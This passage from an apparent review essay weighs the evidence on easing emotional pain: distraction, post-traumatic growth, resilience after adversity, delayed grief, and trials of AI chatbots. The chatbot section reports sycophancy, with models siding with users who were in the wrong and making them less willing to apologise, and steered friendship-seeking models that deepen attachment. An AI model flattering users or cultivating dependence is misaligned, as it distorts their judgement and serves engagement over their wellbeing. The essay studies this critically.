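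Distracting yourself from a painful problem probably won't change how it feels when you return to it. In 2008 Ethan Kross and Özlem Ayduk had people recall a depressing experience and then either distract themselves or analyse it from a distance, as if watching it happen to someone else. Both approaches lowered sadness at first. When the researchers brought the experience up again one or seven days later, the people who had analysed it were less upset than those who had distracted themselves.

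So if the woman is awake at midnight on the day after the crash, a chatbot could sensibly suggest a film or a silly game. But if it does this every time she mentions the crash for three months, it is helping her avoid thinking about it.

### Which treatment for whom

Researchers have mostly tested these treatments on different people, so comparing the sizes of their effects doesn't show which works best. A person might also need more than one. The woman could play Tetris in the first week, distract herself on bad evenings, and still need written exposure in the spring.

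| Treatment | When people use it | For whom | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged exposure | A month or more after the trauma, over about 10 sessions | People with PTSD who can face long retellings | PTSD symptoms, including fear and avoidance |
| Written exposure therapy | A month or more after the trauma, over about 5 sessions | People with PTSD, especially those who might drop out of a longer treatment | PTSD symptoms |
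| Expressive writing | Any time, over 3 or 4 days | People without a disorder; possibly unsuitable for those who ruminate | Distress, very slightly |
| Reminder, then Tetris | From hours to months after the trauma | People with frequent intrusive images; doubtful for PTSD that has lasted many years | How often the images intrude |
| Rumination-focused therapy | When brooding has become a habit, over about 12 sessions | People who are depressed or at risk of it | Rumination and depression |
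| Distraction | For minutes or an evening | Anyone whose mood is low or who is stuck in a loop of thought | Sadness at that moment |

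## Studies that follow people after adversity

Most of the treatment trials measured symptoms and ended within a year. If the President's Council on Bioethics was right that people can gain something by coming to terms with a bad experience, a treatment might relieve their symptoms but prevent that gain without anyone noticing. Researchers have looked for such gains by following people through traumas, bereavements and terrorist attacks, mostly without treating them.

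### The theory of post-traumatic growth

In the mid-1990s the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun began writing about such gains, which they called post-traumatic growth. *Investigating PTG in Cancer Patients* outlines their theory that people rely on basic beliefs to feel safe and plan ahead, and that a trauma can destroy those beliefs. The woman in the car crash may have assumed that nothing very bad happens to careful drivers. She has to work out what to believe instead, and in doing so she may decide to work less and see more of her sister. If their theory is right, anything that spared her this upheaval would also prevent the growth.

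Growth means more than recovery. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018), in *Does Growth Require Suffering?*, imagine a father who withdraws from his partner and friends after his only child dies of leukaemia. He has recovered if those relationships return to what they were, and has grown if they become closer than before because he no longer takes them for granted.

Researchers usually measure growth with a questionnaire that Tedeschi and Calhoun published in 1996. It has 21 statements, such as "I have more compassion for others", and people rate how much they experienced each change as a result of their crisis. The statements cover five areas: relationships, new possibilities, personal strength, spirituality and appreciation of life. *Online Psychosocial Intervention for Nursing Students Who Experienced Intimate Partner Abuse* gives the range of total scores as 0 to 105.

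Many people report growth after adversity. Mangelsdorf's team cite a review that put the share at 58% to 83%, and *A phenomenological exploration of work-related post-traumatic growth among high-functioning adults* gives 30% to 80%. But the lowest answer to each statement on the growth questionnaire is that the change didn't happen, so nobody can report a change for the worse. If a crash brought a woman closer to her sister but made her impatient with everyone else, she would gain points for the closeness and lose none for the impatience.

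### Reported growth and measured change

If the questionnaire asks the woman whether the crash has made her closer to other people, she has to judge how close she is to them now, remember how close she was before, and decide how much of the difference is due to the crash rather than to other events that year. People aren't good at this. They tend to believe that they have improved over time, especially when they are distressed.

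A better method is to ask people how they are currently doing, before a trauma and again afterward, and calculate the change. Since researchers can't predict who will have a trauma, they have to survey many people and wait until some of them do.

In *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009), Patricia Frazier and her colleagues gave students the same questionnaires twice, two months apart, and 122 students reported a traumatic event in between. The growth these students reported was generally unrelated to how much their answers had changed. Students who reported more growth had also become more distressed, while those whose answers had improved had become less distressed.

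Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, repeated the study over a university semester. Of the 221 students who answered both times, 64 had been through a trauma in between. Reported growth and measured change had a non-significant correlation of −0.22. Frazier's team had found a positive correlation of the same size, so the true relationship may well be close to zero. Reported growth again correlated with increased distress (0.43). On average, the 64 students' scores in the five areas of growth fell slightly.

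At the end of the semester, Boals and his co-authors also asked students to recall how they had been doing at the start. Their recollections accounted for only 35% of the variation in the answers they had given three months earlier. Researchers often ask about events from years ago, which people presumably remember less accurately.

Neither study shows that believing you have grown is bad for you. The students were not assigned to hold that belief, and those who felt worst may have had the most reason to look for something good in what had happened. Boals and colleagues point out that the belief could even be helping. A very distressed person might tell herself that a crash has made her stronger and feel a bit better, but still be more distressed than before the crash. Her questionnaires would then show both growth and increased distress, which would make the belief look harmful even though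 it had helped her.

Following people for longer helps to establish whether growth or symptoms came first. *Changing for Better or Worse?* reports on 479 soldiers tested before they went to Iraq and again 5 and 15 months after they came home. Soldiers who reported more growth at 5 months had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress at 15 months. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for symptoms at 5 months, the severity of the soldiers' experiences, and their personality and cognitive ability before they left. The researchers therefore warn against encouraging people to see growth as a way to help them adjust.

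That seems sensible, but 31% of the soldiers had dropped out by the last test, and soldiers who talked up their growth may have had troubles that the questionnaires missed. By contrast, *No pain, no gain* (2019), a study of bereaved people, found that reported growth didn't predict symptoms six months later, nor did symptoms predict growth. If the woman says that the crash has changed her for the better, there is no good reason to argue with her or to conclude that she is recovering.

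### What defenders of growth reply

Defenders of the theory can say that a semester is too short and that most of the students' traumas were too minor. Calhoun and Tedeschi hold that only a "seismic" event, one that shakes a person's core beliefs, can produce growth. The students' traumas included nine transport accidents and eight natural disasters, and we don't know how many of these shook the students' core beliefs.

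Another reply is that some people grow while others only think they have, so averaging them together hides the real cases. *Understanding Posttraumatic Growth Following Lifetime Trauma* reviews studies that sort people into such groups. Those with "constructive" growth cope well and have little distress, those with "illusory" growth stay distressed or get worse, and a "struggling" group reports growth alongside distress. This is plausible, since people respond differently to the same event. But these studies identify growth largely from people's own reports, so someone in the constructive group may have been content all along.

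Mangelsdorf's meta-analysis is a fairer test of the theory. It combines 122 studies, with 98,436 people in total, that measured people repeatedly and covered many kinds of event. Self-esteem, relationships and people's sense of control over their lives tended to improve after both good and bad events, and the researchers found no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect. Meaning in life and spirituality, which are central to the theory, did not improve.

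Even the improvements may have had nothing to do with the events. In most of the studies with a control group, people who had been through the event did not differ significantly from people who hadn't. Many people, particularly young adults, become more confident as they get older, and someone who has had a crash in the meantime may attribute their added confidence to it.

*New findings suggest post-traumatic growth may often be illusory* (Jarrett, 2022) describes an American study by Meghan Owenz and Blaine Fowers of 599 students who were in relationships at the start of a semester. By the end, 100 of them had split up. These students said the break-up had changed them for the better, but their scores hadn't improved, and they had changed no more than the students who were still together. The more optimistic students reported more growth, and so did the more distressed. Those who split up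 rated their distress about as highly as survivors of natural disasters do. They may also have differed from the other students beforehand, which is a weakness of any study that doesn't assign people to groups at random.

More recent work has mostly been discouraging. *Resilience Isn't Found in Trauma*, a 2023 editorial, lists studies that followed people through adversity and found no change or a decline in gratitude, compassion, self-control, openness and wisdom, among other qualities. Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth* reports that some researchers at a 2022 conference called the findings of growth "largely illusory". Some people may still grow, since a group's average can stay the same while some members improve and others get worse. But these results make it unlikely that most people grow, because their improvement would raise the average.

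### Does dampening pain forfeit growth?

Dampening pain would deprive people of growth only if trauma produced real growth fairly often and the pain caused it. There is little evidence of real growth, and even less that pain causes it, because good events were associated with similar improvements and the students who measurably improved were becoming less distressed. In the bereavement study, people with milder symptoms did not go on to report less growth.

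Reporting growth may itself be a way of dampening pain. Students in Frazier's study reported more growth if they coped by looking for something positive in what had happened (a correlation of 0.52), although Boals's team, who asked about coping in general, found no such link. If telling yourself that a crash has made you stronger makes it hurt less, then reports of growth are poor evidence that people should put up with the pain.

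Still, researchers have not tested the claim directly. They could question paramedics before a bad call-out, randomly assign those badly shaken by it to early treatment or none, and repeat the questions two years later. But such a trial would not measure something else the Council cared about. A man may value how he came through his grief as part of his life story, even if he is no wiser or kinder than before, and no questionnaire score could show that he is mistaken.

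### Lifetime adversity and resilience

Another argument for leaving pain alone is that hardship prepares people to cope with later hardship, as exercise strengthens a muscle. On this view, too much hardship is damaging, but people who have had none are less able to cope when it comes.

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, Seery, Holman and Silver (2010) followed 2,398 Americans from a nationally representative panel. They asked which of 37 bad events people had ever experienced, including assault, divorce and the death of a parent, and counted up to four instances of each. Over the next two years, they measured distress, life satisfaction, symptoms related to the September 11 attacks, and how much health problems interfered with work and social life. On all four measures, people who had experienced some adversity did better than those who had experienced a lot or none.

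The researchers fitted a curve to each measure. For impairment, it was:

impairment = constant − 0.358 × adversity + 0.124 × adversity²

Both quantities are in standard deviations, and the adversity scale compresses high counts, so going from one event to two matters more than going from eleven to twelve. The curve is lowest where adversity is 0.358 / (2 × 0.124), or about 1.44. Impairment there is 0.26 standard deviations lower than with no adversity. At one standard deviation above average adversity, impairment is 0.46 standard deviations higher than at the lowest point. For the other three measures, the same calculation gives a small benefit of some adversity over none, between 0.13 and 0.29 standard deviations.

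People with some past adversity also coped better with new trouble. After a bad event in the previous six months, their distress rose less than that of people with no past adversity or a great deal of it.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to a hard life, and the case for toughening depends on just 194 people who reported no adversity. Their average age was 44, so it is odd that none reported even a bereavement. Some may have forgotten, or preferred not to say. They also rated themselves as less conscientious than people with two to four events did, so they may have been more likely to skip through the list of 37 questions. Seery and colleagues found that the group was not younger, more isolated or less likely to have a job than people with a few events, and adjusting for personality didn't remove the curve. But when they analysed raw rather than compressed scores, the advantage of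 some adversity over none was no longer significant for distress. The people most damaged by adversity may also have been missing, because people in prison or a psychiatric ward are unlikely to answer surveys at home.

Attempts to find the same curve elsewhere have had mixed results. The 2024 paper *Interactions of the CSF3R polymorphism and early stress on future orientation* says that later research has "largely supported" the curve, citing breast cancer survivors as an example. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* describes laboratory work in which people with moderate past adversity felt less pain during a cold-water test.

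Studies that repeatedly measure the same people have been less favourable to the idea that some adversity toughens people. In *Lifetime Adversity in the Context of Monthly Adversity and Psychological Well-Being* (2022), researchers questioned 358 Americans aged 50 to 65 every month for two years. When something bad happened, people with more past adversity became more depressed and anxious than others did. Only the results for life satisfaction gave a limited hint of toughening. If 8% of the participants had no past adversity, as in the 2010 study, that group had only about 29 people, too few to test the low-adversity end of the curve well. *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity* mentions a study in which adolescents whose parents were under moderate stress were the least distressed at one point in time, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers followed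 them.

Even if the curve is real, it is weak evidence on whether to treat the woman's distress. People with two to four bad events tended to do best, but the typical person in the 2010 study had already had seven, so for most adults another one predicts worse health. The curve also counts events, and easing her distress doesn't change how many she has had. She may become tougher by discovering that she can cope. If so, a treatment that helps her drive again could toughen her more than another year of nightmares. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* suggests that people who have been through trauma may have better control over their memories, so some of their resilience could come from practice at dampening those memories.

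The 2023 editorial proposes that people develop resilience through challenges they choose, such as training for a marathon or taking a difficult maths class. This supports letting a friend make some of their own difficult phone calls to an insurer, but it doesn't justify letting them suffer from PTSD.

### Americans who declined to write about September 11

Many people assume that someone who doesn't talk about a trauma will have problems later. After a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, a psychiatrist said on American television that students should express their emotions so that buried feelings wouldn't surprise them later in life. If he was right, people who decline a chance to express themselves should do worse over the following years.

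On September 11, 2001, a survey company e-mailed its panel of Americans and invited them to share their thoughts on the day's events if they wished. In *Expressing Thoughts and Feelings Following a Collective Trauma* (2008), Seery, Silver and colleagues later followed 2,138 people who had read the invitation, of whom 1,559 had written something and 579 had declined.

Over the next two years, the people who had written had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who had declined, by 0.20 standard deviations in the first six months and 0.19 in the second year. The two groups did not differ significantly in general distress. Among those who had written, people who wrote more were slightly more distressed later and had more physical illnesses. The people who had declined showed no sign of a delayed reaction.

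Most of these people had only watched the attacks on television, but the difference was larger among those who lived within 25 miles of the World Trade Center, at about 0.7 standard deviations, though they made up only 6% of the sample. The people who ignored the e-mail seem to have been less inclined to talk in general, rather than talking to their families instead of writing. Two weeks after the attacks, they reported venting less and seeking less emotional support than the writers did.

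The study doesn't show that keeping quiet eases trauma, despite the BBC News headline *Bottling it up 'can ease trauma'* (2008). People chose whether to write, and the more upset they were, the more they probably had to say. Writers were already more stressed two weeks after the attacks. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in the first six months was no longer significant, and the one in the second year fell to 0.10. They also knew little about people's mental health before the attacks, beyond whether a doctor had ever diagnosed depression or anxiety. Seery and colleagues accept that the writers might have been even worse off if they hadn't written. Nobody replied to what people wrote, so the study didn't test the effect of talking to a kind friend.

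The study does show that declining to talk is a poor warning sign. Many of the 579 were probably quiet because they were all right. If the woman tells a chatbot that she doesn't want to discuss the crash, the chatbot has no reason to treat this as a symptom. The debriefing trials are another reason not to press her.

### Grief that people don't show

Psychologists have made a similar assumption about bereavement, but reviews cited by Seery and colleagues found no good evidence for it. The assumption is that a widow who seems calm is in denial and her grief will return later in a worse form. Seery and colleagues also cite a 1993 paper in which clinicians frequently endorsed this idea of delayed grief.

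Much of the evidence against delayed grief comes from the psychologist George Bonanno. In 1995 he and his colleagues reported on interviews with people whose husband or wife had died about six months earlier. Some said they felt little distress as they talked about the death, although their hearts were racing. Psychologists call this repressive coping, a habit of turning attention away from threatening feelings, usually without deciding to. These people had relatively mild grief 14 months after the death, whereas they should have got worse if the feelings were building up.

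Bonanno and Dacher Keltner then analysed bereaved people's faces during interviews. In a 1997 paper they reported that people who showed more negative emotion, especially anger, had more severe grief later, while those who smiled and laughed more had less. This held after they adjusted for how much grief people reported at the interview. In 2001 Bonanno and Nigel Field reported finding no evidence of delayed grief in bereaved people they had followed for five years.

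These studies were small, and people who couldn't bear to be interviewed about a death probably stayed away. The people who kept calm may also have been sturdier to begin with, or have had less to grieve for. A larger study, which Bonanno's team published in 2002, helps address this last possibility because researchers had interviewed the participants before they were widowed. Of 205 older people who later lost a spouse, nearly half had few symptoms of depression both before the death and throughout the 18 months after it. Their marriages had been no colder than those of the other participants.

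Some psychologists think such figures exaggerate how common resilience is. Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar argued in 2016 that the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions in the statistical models. The choice of participants matters too. UNSW Sydney's *Childhood trauma doesn’t determine your future, new 12-year study shows* (2026) reports that two thirds of people with childhood trauma maintained moderate to high well-being as adults, compared with more than 85% of those without it. But the participants were healthy adult twins, so the study probably missed some of the people whom childhood trauma had harmed most.

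Delayed harm does seem to occur after childhood adversity. Psychiatric News' *Impacts of Childhood Adversity on Mental Health May Be Delayed* (2023) describes a study in which William Copeland and colleagues followed American children into adulthood. Some had faced several adversities without developing a mental disorder in childhood. *Children Who Do Not Develop Mental Health Problems Early In Life* reports that, compared with people who had grown up with little adversity and no disorder, this group had nearly 3 times the risk of anxiety and 4.5 times the risk of depression as adults.

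This is a serious reason not to assume that a child who seems fine will stay fine. It doesn't show that the children should have shown more distress, because they were compared with children who had faced little adversity. Poverty and family trouble can also do harm for years, whereas a crash is over in seconds. PTSD can appear late, but a 2007 review by Bernice Andrews and colleagues found that this was rare in people with no earlier symptoms.

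Bonanno's later work suggests that being able to choose whether to show emotion matters more than being reserved or expressive. Soon after the September 11 attacks, his team tested how well 101 students in New York could exaggerate or hide their emotions when asked. Those who were good at both were less distressed by the end of their second year, even after accounting for their initial distress. The researchers measured this ability but didn't teach it, so the students who had it may have been better off for other reasons.

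## Controlled experiments with AI chatbots and companions

The people who declined to write about September 11 chose to stay quiet, whereas a chatbot that changes the subject makes that choice for its user. To test whether this helps, researchers could recruit people who want to talk about something painful and randomly assign them to a chatbot that stays on the topic or one that steers them to another. None of the experiments described here did exactly that, but two large ones came close by assigning people from the start to talk about either personal matters or something else.

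### Four weeks with a friendlier or colder model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two experiments with 3,534 UK adults to study how regular conversations with a model that shows friendship-seeking behavior affect people. They controlled the strength of that behavior.

To do this they trained a steering vector for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text:

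steered activations = ordinary activations + strength × vector

At a strength of +1, the model joked, talked about its feelings and took a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal. The experiments used these two settings and three in between. Steering a model this way is more complicated than giving it a written instruction to be friendly, but it is harder for users to undo. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

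In the main experiment, 2,028 people signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them reached the final session. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths and to a model that either remembered earlier chats or didn't. They also assigned half to talk about emotional and personal matters, such as health, work and relationships, and the other half to debate UK government policy.

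After one chat, people rated the friendlier models (those with a strength above zero) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones (those with a strength below zero). By the twentieth chat the gap was only 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the friendly models and risen for the cold ones. Over the month, people found the friendly models no more helpful than the cold ones.

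Mood followed a similar course. People in the emotional group rated their mood before and after each chat, and a friendlier model left them feeling better than a colder one did, by about 2.5 percentage points of the scale. With the friendlier models, mood after a chat fell by 0.12 points per session, or roughly 2.3 points between the first chat and the twentieth. With the colder models it fell by 0.04 points per session, which was not statistically significant. (A significant decline in one group but not the other doesn't by itself show that they declined at different rates.)

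Meanwhile, people grew more attached to the models. Every Friday, they rated how sad they were that the week's chats were over. Those with friendlier models were sadder by 6 points out of 100. Sadness rose over the month with every kind of model, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Yet they felt less and less that the model understood them. People with friendlier models also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

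The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they became sadder about the chats ending while liking the model less. They estimated that one extra person would fall into this group for every 23 who used a friendlier model instead of a colder one. "Dependency" is a strong word for this, since the classification depended only on the direction of the two trends. Someone whose sadness rose by a point while their liking fell slightly would count. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend time saying goodbye to the model for no extra pay, but people who used friendlier models were not clearly more likely to do so, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest model.

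After a month, the friendlier models had made no difference to emotional health, measured by a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect was probably very small. The models also made no clear difference to loneliness and social connection. A company that chose between these models by asking people how they felt after the first chat would have picked a friendlier one without improving its users' emotional health a month later.

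### Talking about a problem or about something else

People who spent the month on emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11), so the average person in the emotional group was doing better than about 48% of the politics group. The difference is too small to worry an individual user, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a daily chat about your feelings does you good.

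It is unclear whether emotional chats did slight harm or debating politics did slight good. The emotional group also rated its mood before and after every chat, while the politics group rated its views on policy. A month of rating their moods may have made people in that group more likely to report small troubles at the end.

Kirk and colleagues tried to settle this with a second experiment, in which 1,506 other people had a single chat and answered the health questions again about five weeks later. People who had debated politics for a month had emotional health 0.09 standard deviations better than this single-chat group, while people who had discussed emotional topics were about the same as the group (a difference of 0.01). The researchers therefore suggest that emotional chats did no direct harm but were a missed opportunity to improve emotional health.

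This comparison is weaker than the others because nobody randomly assigned people to a month of chats or to one. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people who commit to four weeks of daily sessions may be better organised, or have more free time, than people who sign up for one. They also had a month of paid daily activity, which might do some good whatever the topic. (The interval printed for the politics result, 0.08 to 0.25, looks like a misprint, since it isn't centred on 0.09. If it is about as wide as the interval for the emotional group, it should run from roughly 0.03 to 0.15.)

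Researchers at MIT and OpenAI published another month-long trial, with 981 participants, in 2025. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In the British experiment, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the model more than people who debated politics. The two trials used different comparison groups, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but neither gives good reason to encourage people to discuss their feelings with a chatbot every day.

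In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a single 20-minute chat. They recruited 2,302 UK adults and randomly assigned most to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss their hobbies. Everyone used GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. More than 60% said they had followed it even when it had serious consequences or was hard to reverse.

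This did not make them better off. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than people who had talked about hobbies, but the groups no longer differed by the follow-up. People who followed the advice had better well-being than people who ignored it, but the difference was at least as large among people given tips about their hobbies. People who act on advice, or say they do, may simply be those whose lives were improving anyway.

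The hobby group also shows why a comparison group matters when researchers look for harm. In every condition, about 6% to 8% of people crossed a questionnaire's threshold for likely depression or anxiety between the first session and the follow-up. If everyone had discussed a problem, researchers might have blamed the advice for these cases.

Chatting about hobbies resembles distraction, and the result resembles the older experiments in which distraction improved people's mood for a while but didn't change how they felt about the problem later. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had also found that talking to a chatbot improves well-being at the time. But most people in Luettgau's trial weren't in distress, and a filter blocked any reply that looked harmful. The trial also had no group that didn't chat at all,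 so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. (Two of the authors had ties to Limbic AI, a company that makes AI tools for mental health care.)

### A chatbot that challenged a painful belief

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, used a chatbot called *overit* that asked people about a breakup instead of steering them away from it. The chatbot then looked for a belief that might be keeping them unhappy, such as that they weren't good enough. It asked about the evidence for and against this belief, raised "what if" questions that pointed to other explanations, and finally asked people to describe what had changed. The conversation took about 20 minutes.

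The chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One call to the model wrote each reply, and a separate call checked how far the conversation had progressed. The chatbot couldn't move on to the "what if" questions until this check showed that a painful belief had come up. The researchers split the work this way because a model told to both comfort and challenge people tends to default to comforting them.

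The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and Britain to the chatbot or to surveys alone. Among those who answered a week later, scores on a breakup distress questionnaire had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the survey group, from a starting average of about 36. They report a standardised difference of −0.70, calculated by dividing by the spread of people's changes in score. Dividing by the spread of the starting scores, which is larger, gives about −0.5, still a good result for one conversation.

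About a month after the session, the difference had shrunk to −0.26. The chatbot group had kept its improvement, but the survey group had partly caught up. Its scores had fallen by 7.3 points, compared with 9.8 in the chatbot group. Menzel and his co-authors suggest that the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing where people ended up. Faster recovery would still help, especially for someone who is miserable now. But the average breakup in the survey group was already 20 months old, so natural recovery probably doesn't explain much of a 7-point fall in five weeks. People may have joined the study when they felt unusually bad, or given lower answers because they were repeating the questionnaire.

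A third of the participants (32.7%) didn't complete the one-week follow-up. Similar shares dropped out of both groups, but they may have left for different reasons. Some people may have left the chatbot group because they hated having their beliefs challenged, which didn't happen to people who only filled in surveys. If the 42 people missing from the chatbot group hadn't improved at all, while those missing from the survey group had improved as much as the rest of that group, the chatbot's advantage would fall from about 5.5 points to 2.3. The one-month survey was even more selective, because it went only to people who had finished the first day's tasks, which excluded 27 of the 121 people assigned to the chatbot.

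A bigger problem is that the trial had no active control, a group that spends the same time on something else that might plausibly help. People in the chatbot group told their story, got sympathetic replies and, unlike the survey group, saw their distress presented as a "recovery score". Any of this could have made them feel better, whether or not the chatbot challenged a belief. The researchers based the conversation partly on reconsolidation theory but acknowledge that the trial can't show whether anyone's memory changed. They call for a comparison with a chatbot that is only supportive. Comparing *overit* with a chatbot that spends 20 minutes on a quiz would be just as useful.

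Still, the result fits the findings on human listeners, who reduced people's distress about a film by encouraging them to see it differently but not by validating their feelings. A chatbot can also raise a painful subject without making most people worse, since 85% of the chatbot group who answered at one week were less distressed than before. But we can't infer from this what would happen if a chatbot questioned the woman's beliefs the day after her crash. The debriefing trials are better evidence on that, and they provide no reason to try it.

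### Chatbots that take the user's side

Friendlier chatbots also tend to be more agreeable. In tests of the steered Llama model, sycophantic answers rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, slightly beyond the range that participants used.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how such agreement affects people who have quarrelled with someone. They first measured how common it is. Across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

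Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in all. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that responded in one of these two ways.

People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot about their own conflict thought they were more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by about half a point. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

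Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot more highly and trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was about 13% higher. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers partly to this intention, and nobody checked whether people did go back. But a developer who trains a model on users' ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from approval making people less willing to make amends and how much from disapproval making them more willing. (The cheating experiment on guilt had the same weakness.) The researchers tried out neutral replies, but people often took them as approval, so a chatbot that merely listens may seem to agree. It's also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, and people who are in the right don't always owe an apology.

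These experiments didn't test steering people away from distress, because everyone kept talking about the quarrel. They mainly measured people's judgements and intentions, not how upset they were. The results matter here because agreeing with someone is an easy way to make her feel better. If the woman was looking at her phone before the crash, a chatbot could soothe her by saying that anyone would have done the same, but that might make her less likely to apologise to the other driver.

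### Trials of well-being chatbots

In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built specifically to improve mental health, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressed people who used Therabot had improved by 6.1 points on a depression questionnaire, compared with 2.6 points for those on a waiting list. The difference is large, but the comparison was only with a waiting list, and the researchers monitored the conversations for safety, which an ordinary app might not do.

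*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three American colleges. Its chatbot asks people how they feel, talks to them briefly and suggests an activity, such as keeping a journal, going for a walk or complimenting a friend. About half the students got the app for six weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also did somewhat better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of well-being. Their negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change compared with the waiting list. If these results are right, the app made life a little more pleasant without dampening anything. We might expect this when most users aren't ill and spend only 5 to 20 minutes a week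 on it.

Even the six favourable results call for caution. Their p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, and because the trial tested about a dozen outcomes, none would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Students also knew whether they had the app, and may have felt they ought to report a benefit. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The authors without ties to the company ran recruitment and data collection, which helps, but a team with no stake in the app should repeat the trial, comparing the app with another activity that students might also expect to help.

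Two smaller studies from 2026 compared one chatbot with another. In one, Tsai, Cherng and colleagues (2026) designed Moodie, a chatbot for people who worry that others are having a good time without them. For a week, ten people used Moodie for at least 15 minutes a day while eleven used ordinary GPT-4o. Both groups worried less and said they ruminated less. People with Moodie felt more emotionally supported, but they didn't improve any more than the others. With groups this small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.3 standard deviations or larger. There was also no group without a chatbot, so both groups might have improved without one.

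In *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 60 adults talked to a chatbot about recent stress every other day for four weeks. For half of them, the chatbot also had data on their sleep, heart rate and activity from a smart ring. Stress fell by 14.2% in that group and 3.6% in the other, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers grouped people by which flyer they had answered rather than at random, and only one flyer offered the chance to try a ring.

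### Which experiments tested steering people away

| Experiment | What people did with the chatbot | Comparison | Tested steering away from distress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, by topic | Debated politics | Discussed emotional topics | Partly |
| Kirk and colleagues, by friendliness | Talked to a friendlier model | Talked to a colder model | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Talked about hobbies | Discussed a personal problem | Partly |
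| Menzel and colleagues | Had a painful belief challenged | Filled in surveys | No, the opposite |
| Cheng and colleagues | Got approval in a conflict | Got disapproval | No |
| Cachia and colleagues | Used a well-being app | Waiting list | No |
| Tsai and colleagues | Used a specialised chatbot | Used GPT-4o | No |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Used a chatbot with data from a ring | Used one without the data | No |

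The two experiments marked "partly" suggest that talking about something else is at least as good for most people as talking about their problems. But the participants knew from the start what they would discuss, so the results don't show how people react when a chatbot unexpectedly changes the subject. The woman who writes to a chatbot about her crash and gets a question about football may feel ignored or relieved, or she might stop mentioning the crash to anyone.

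In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, to test whether it mattered if the chatbot knew personal details about them. An earlier pilot with 119 people had revealed the reverse problem, with the chatbot sometimes making conversations more emotional, so the researchers told every version to avoid this. They were right to protect their participants, but this meant the main trial couldn't show whether a chatbot that heightens people's feelings leaves them worse off than one that doesn't.

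For a direct test, researchers could recruit people who want to talk about a recent upsetting event, excluding anyone in crisis, and randomly assign them to one of three chatbots. One would gently change the subject, one would keep to the event, and one would ask people which they preferred. The researchers could measure mood that evening, count intrusive memories in a diary for a week, and ask three months later about symptoms and whether people had dealt with any practical problems. With about 175 people in each group, or 525 in total, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two chatbots. That total is about a quarter of the number who signed up for four weeks of chats with the steered model.

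## Evidence from AI and photo-memory products in use

Until someone runs such a trial, we have to rely on chat logs and surveys from people using these products in their own lives, and on tests with simulated users. These suggest that some chatbots can fail distressed people by going over a painful subject with them again and again, and others by hurrying past it.

### Chat logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them

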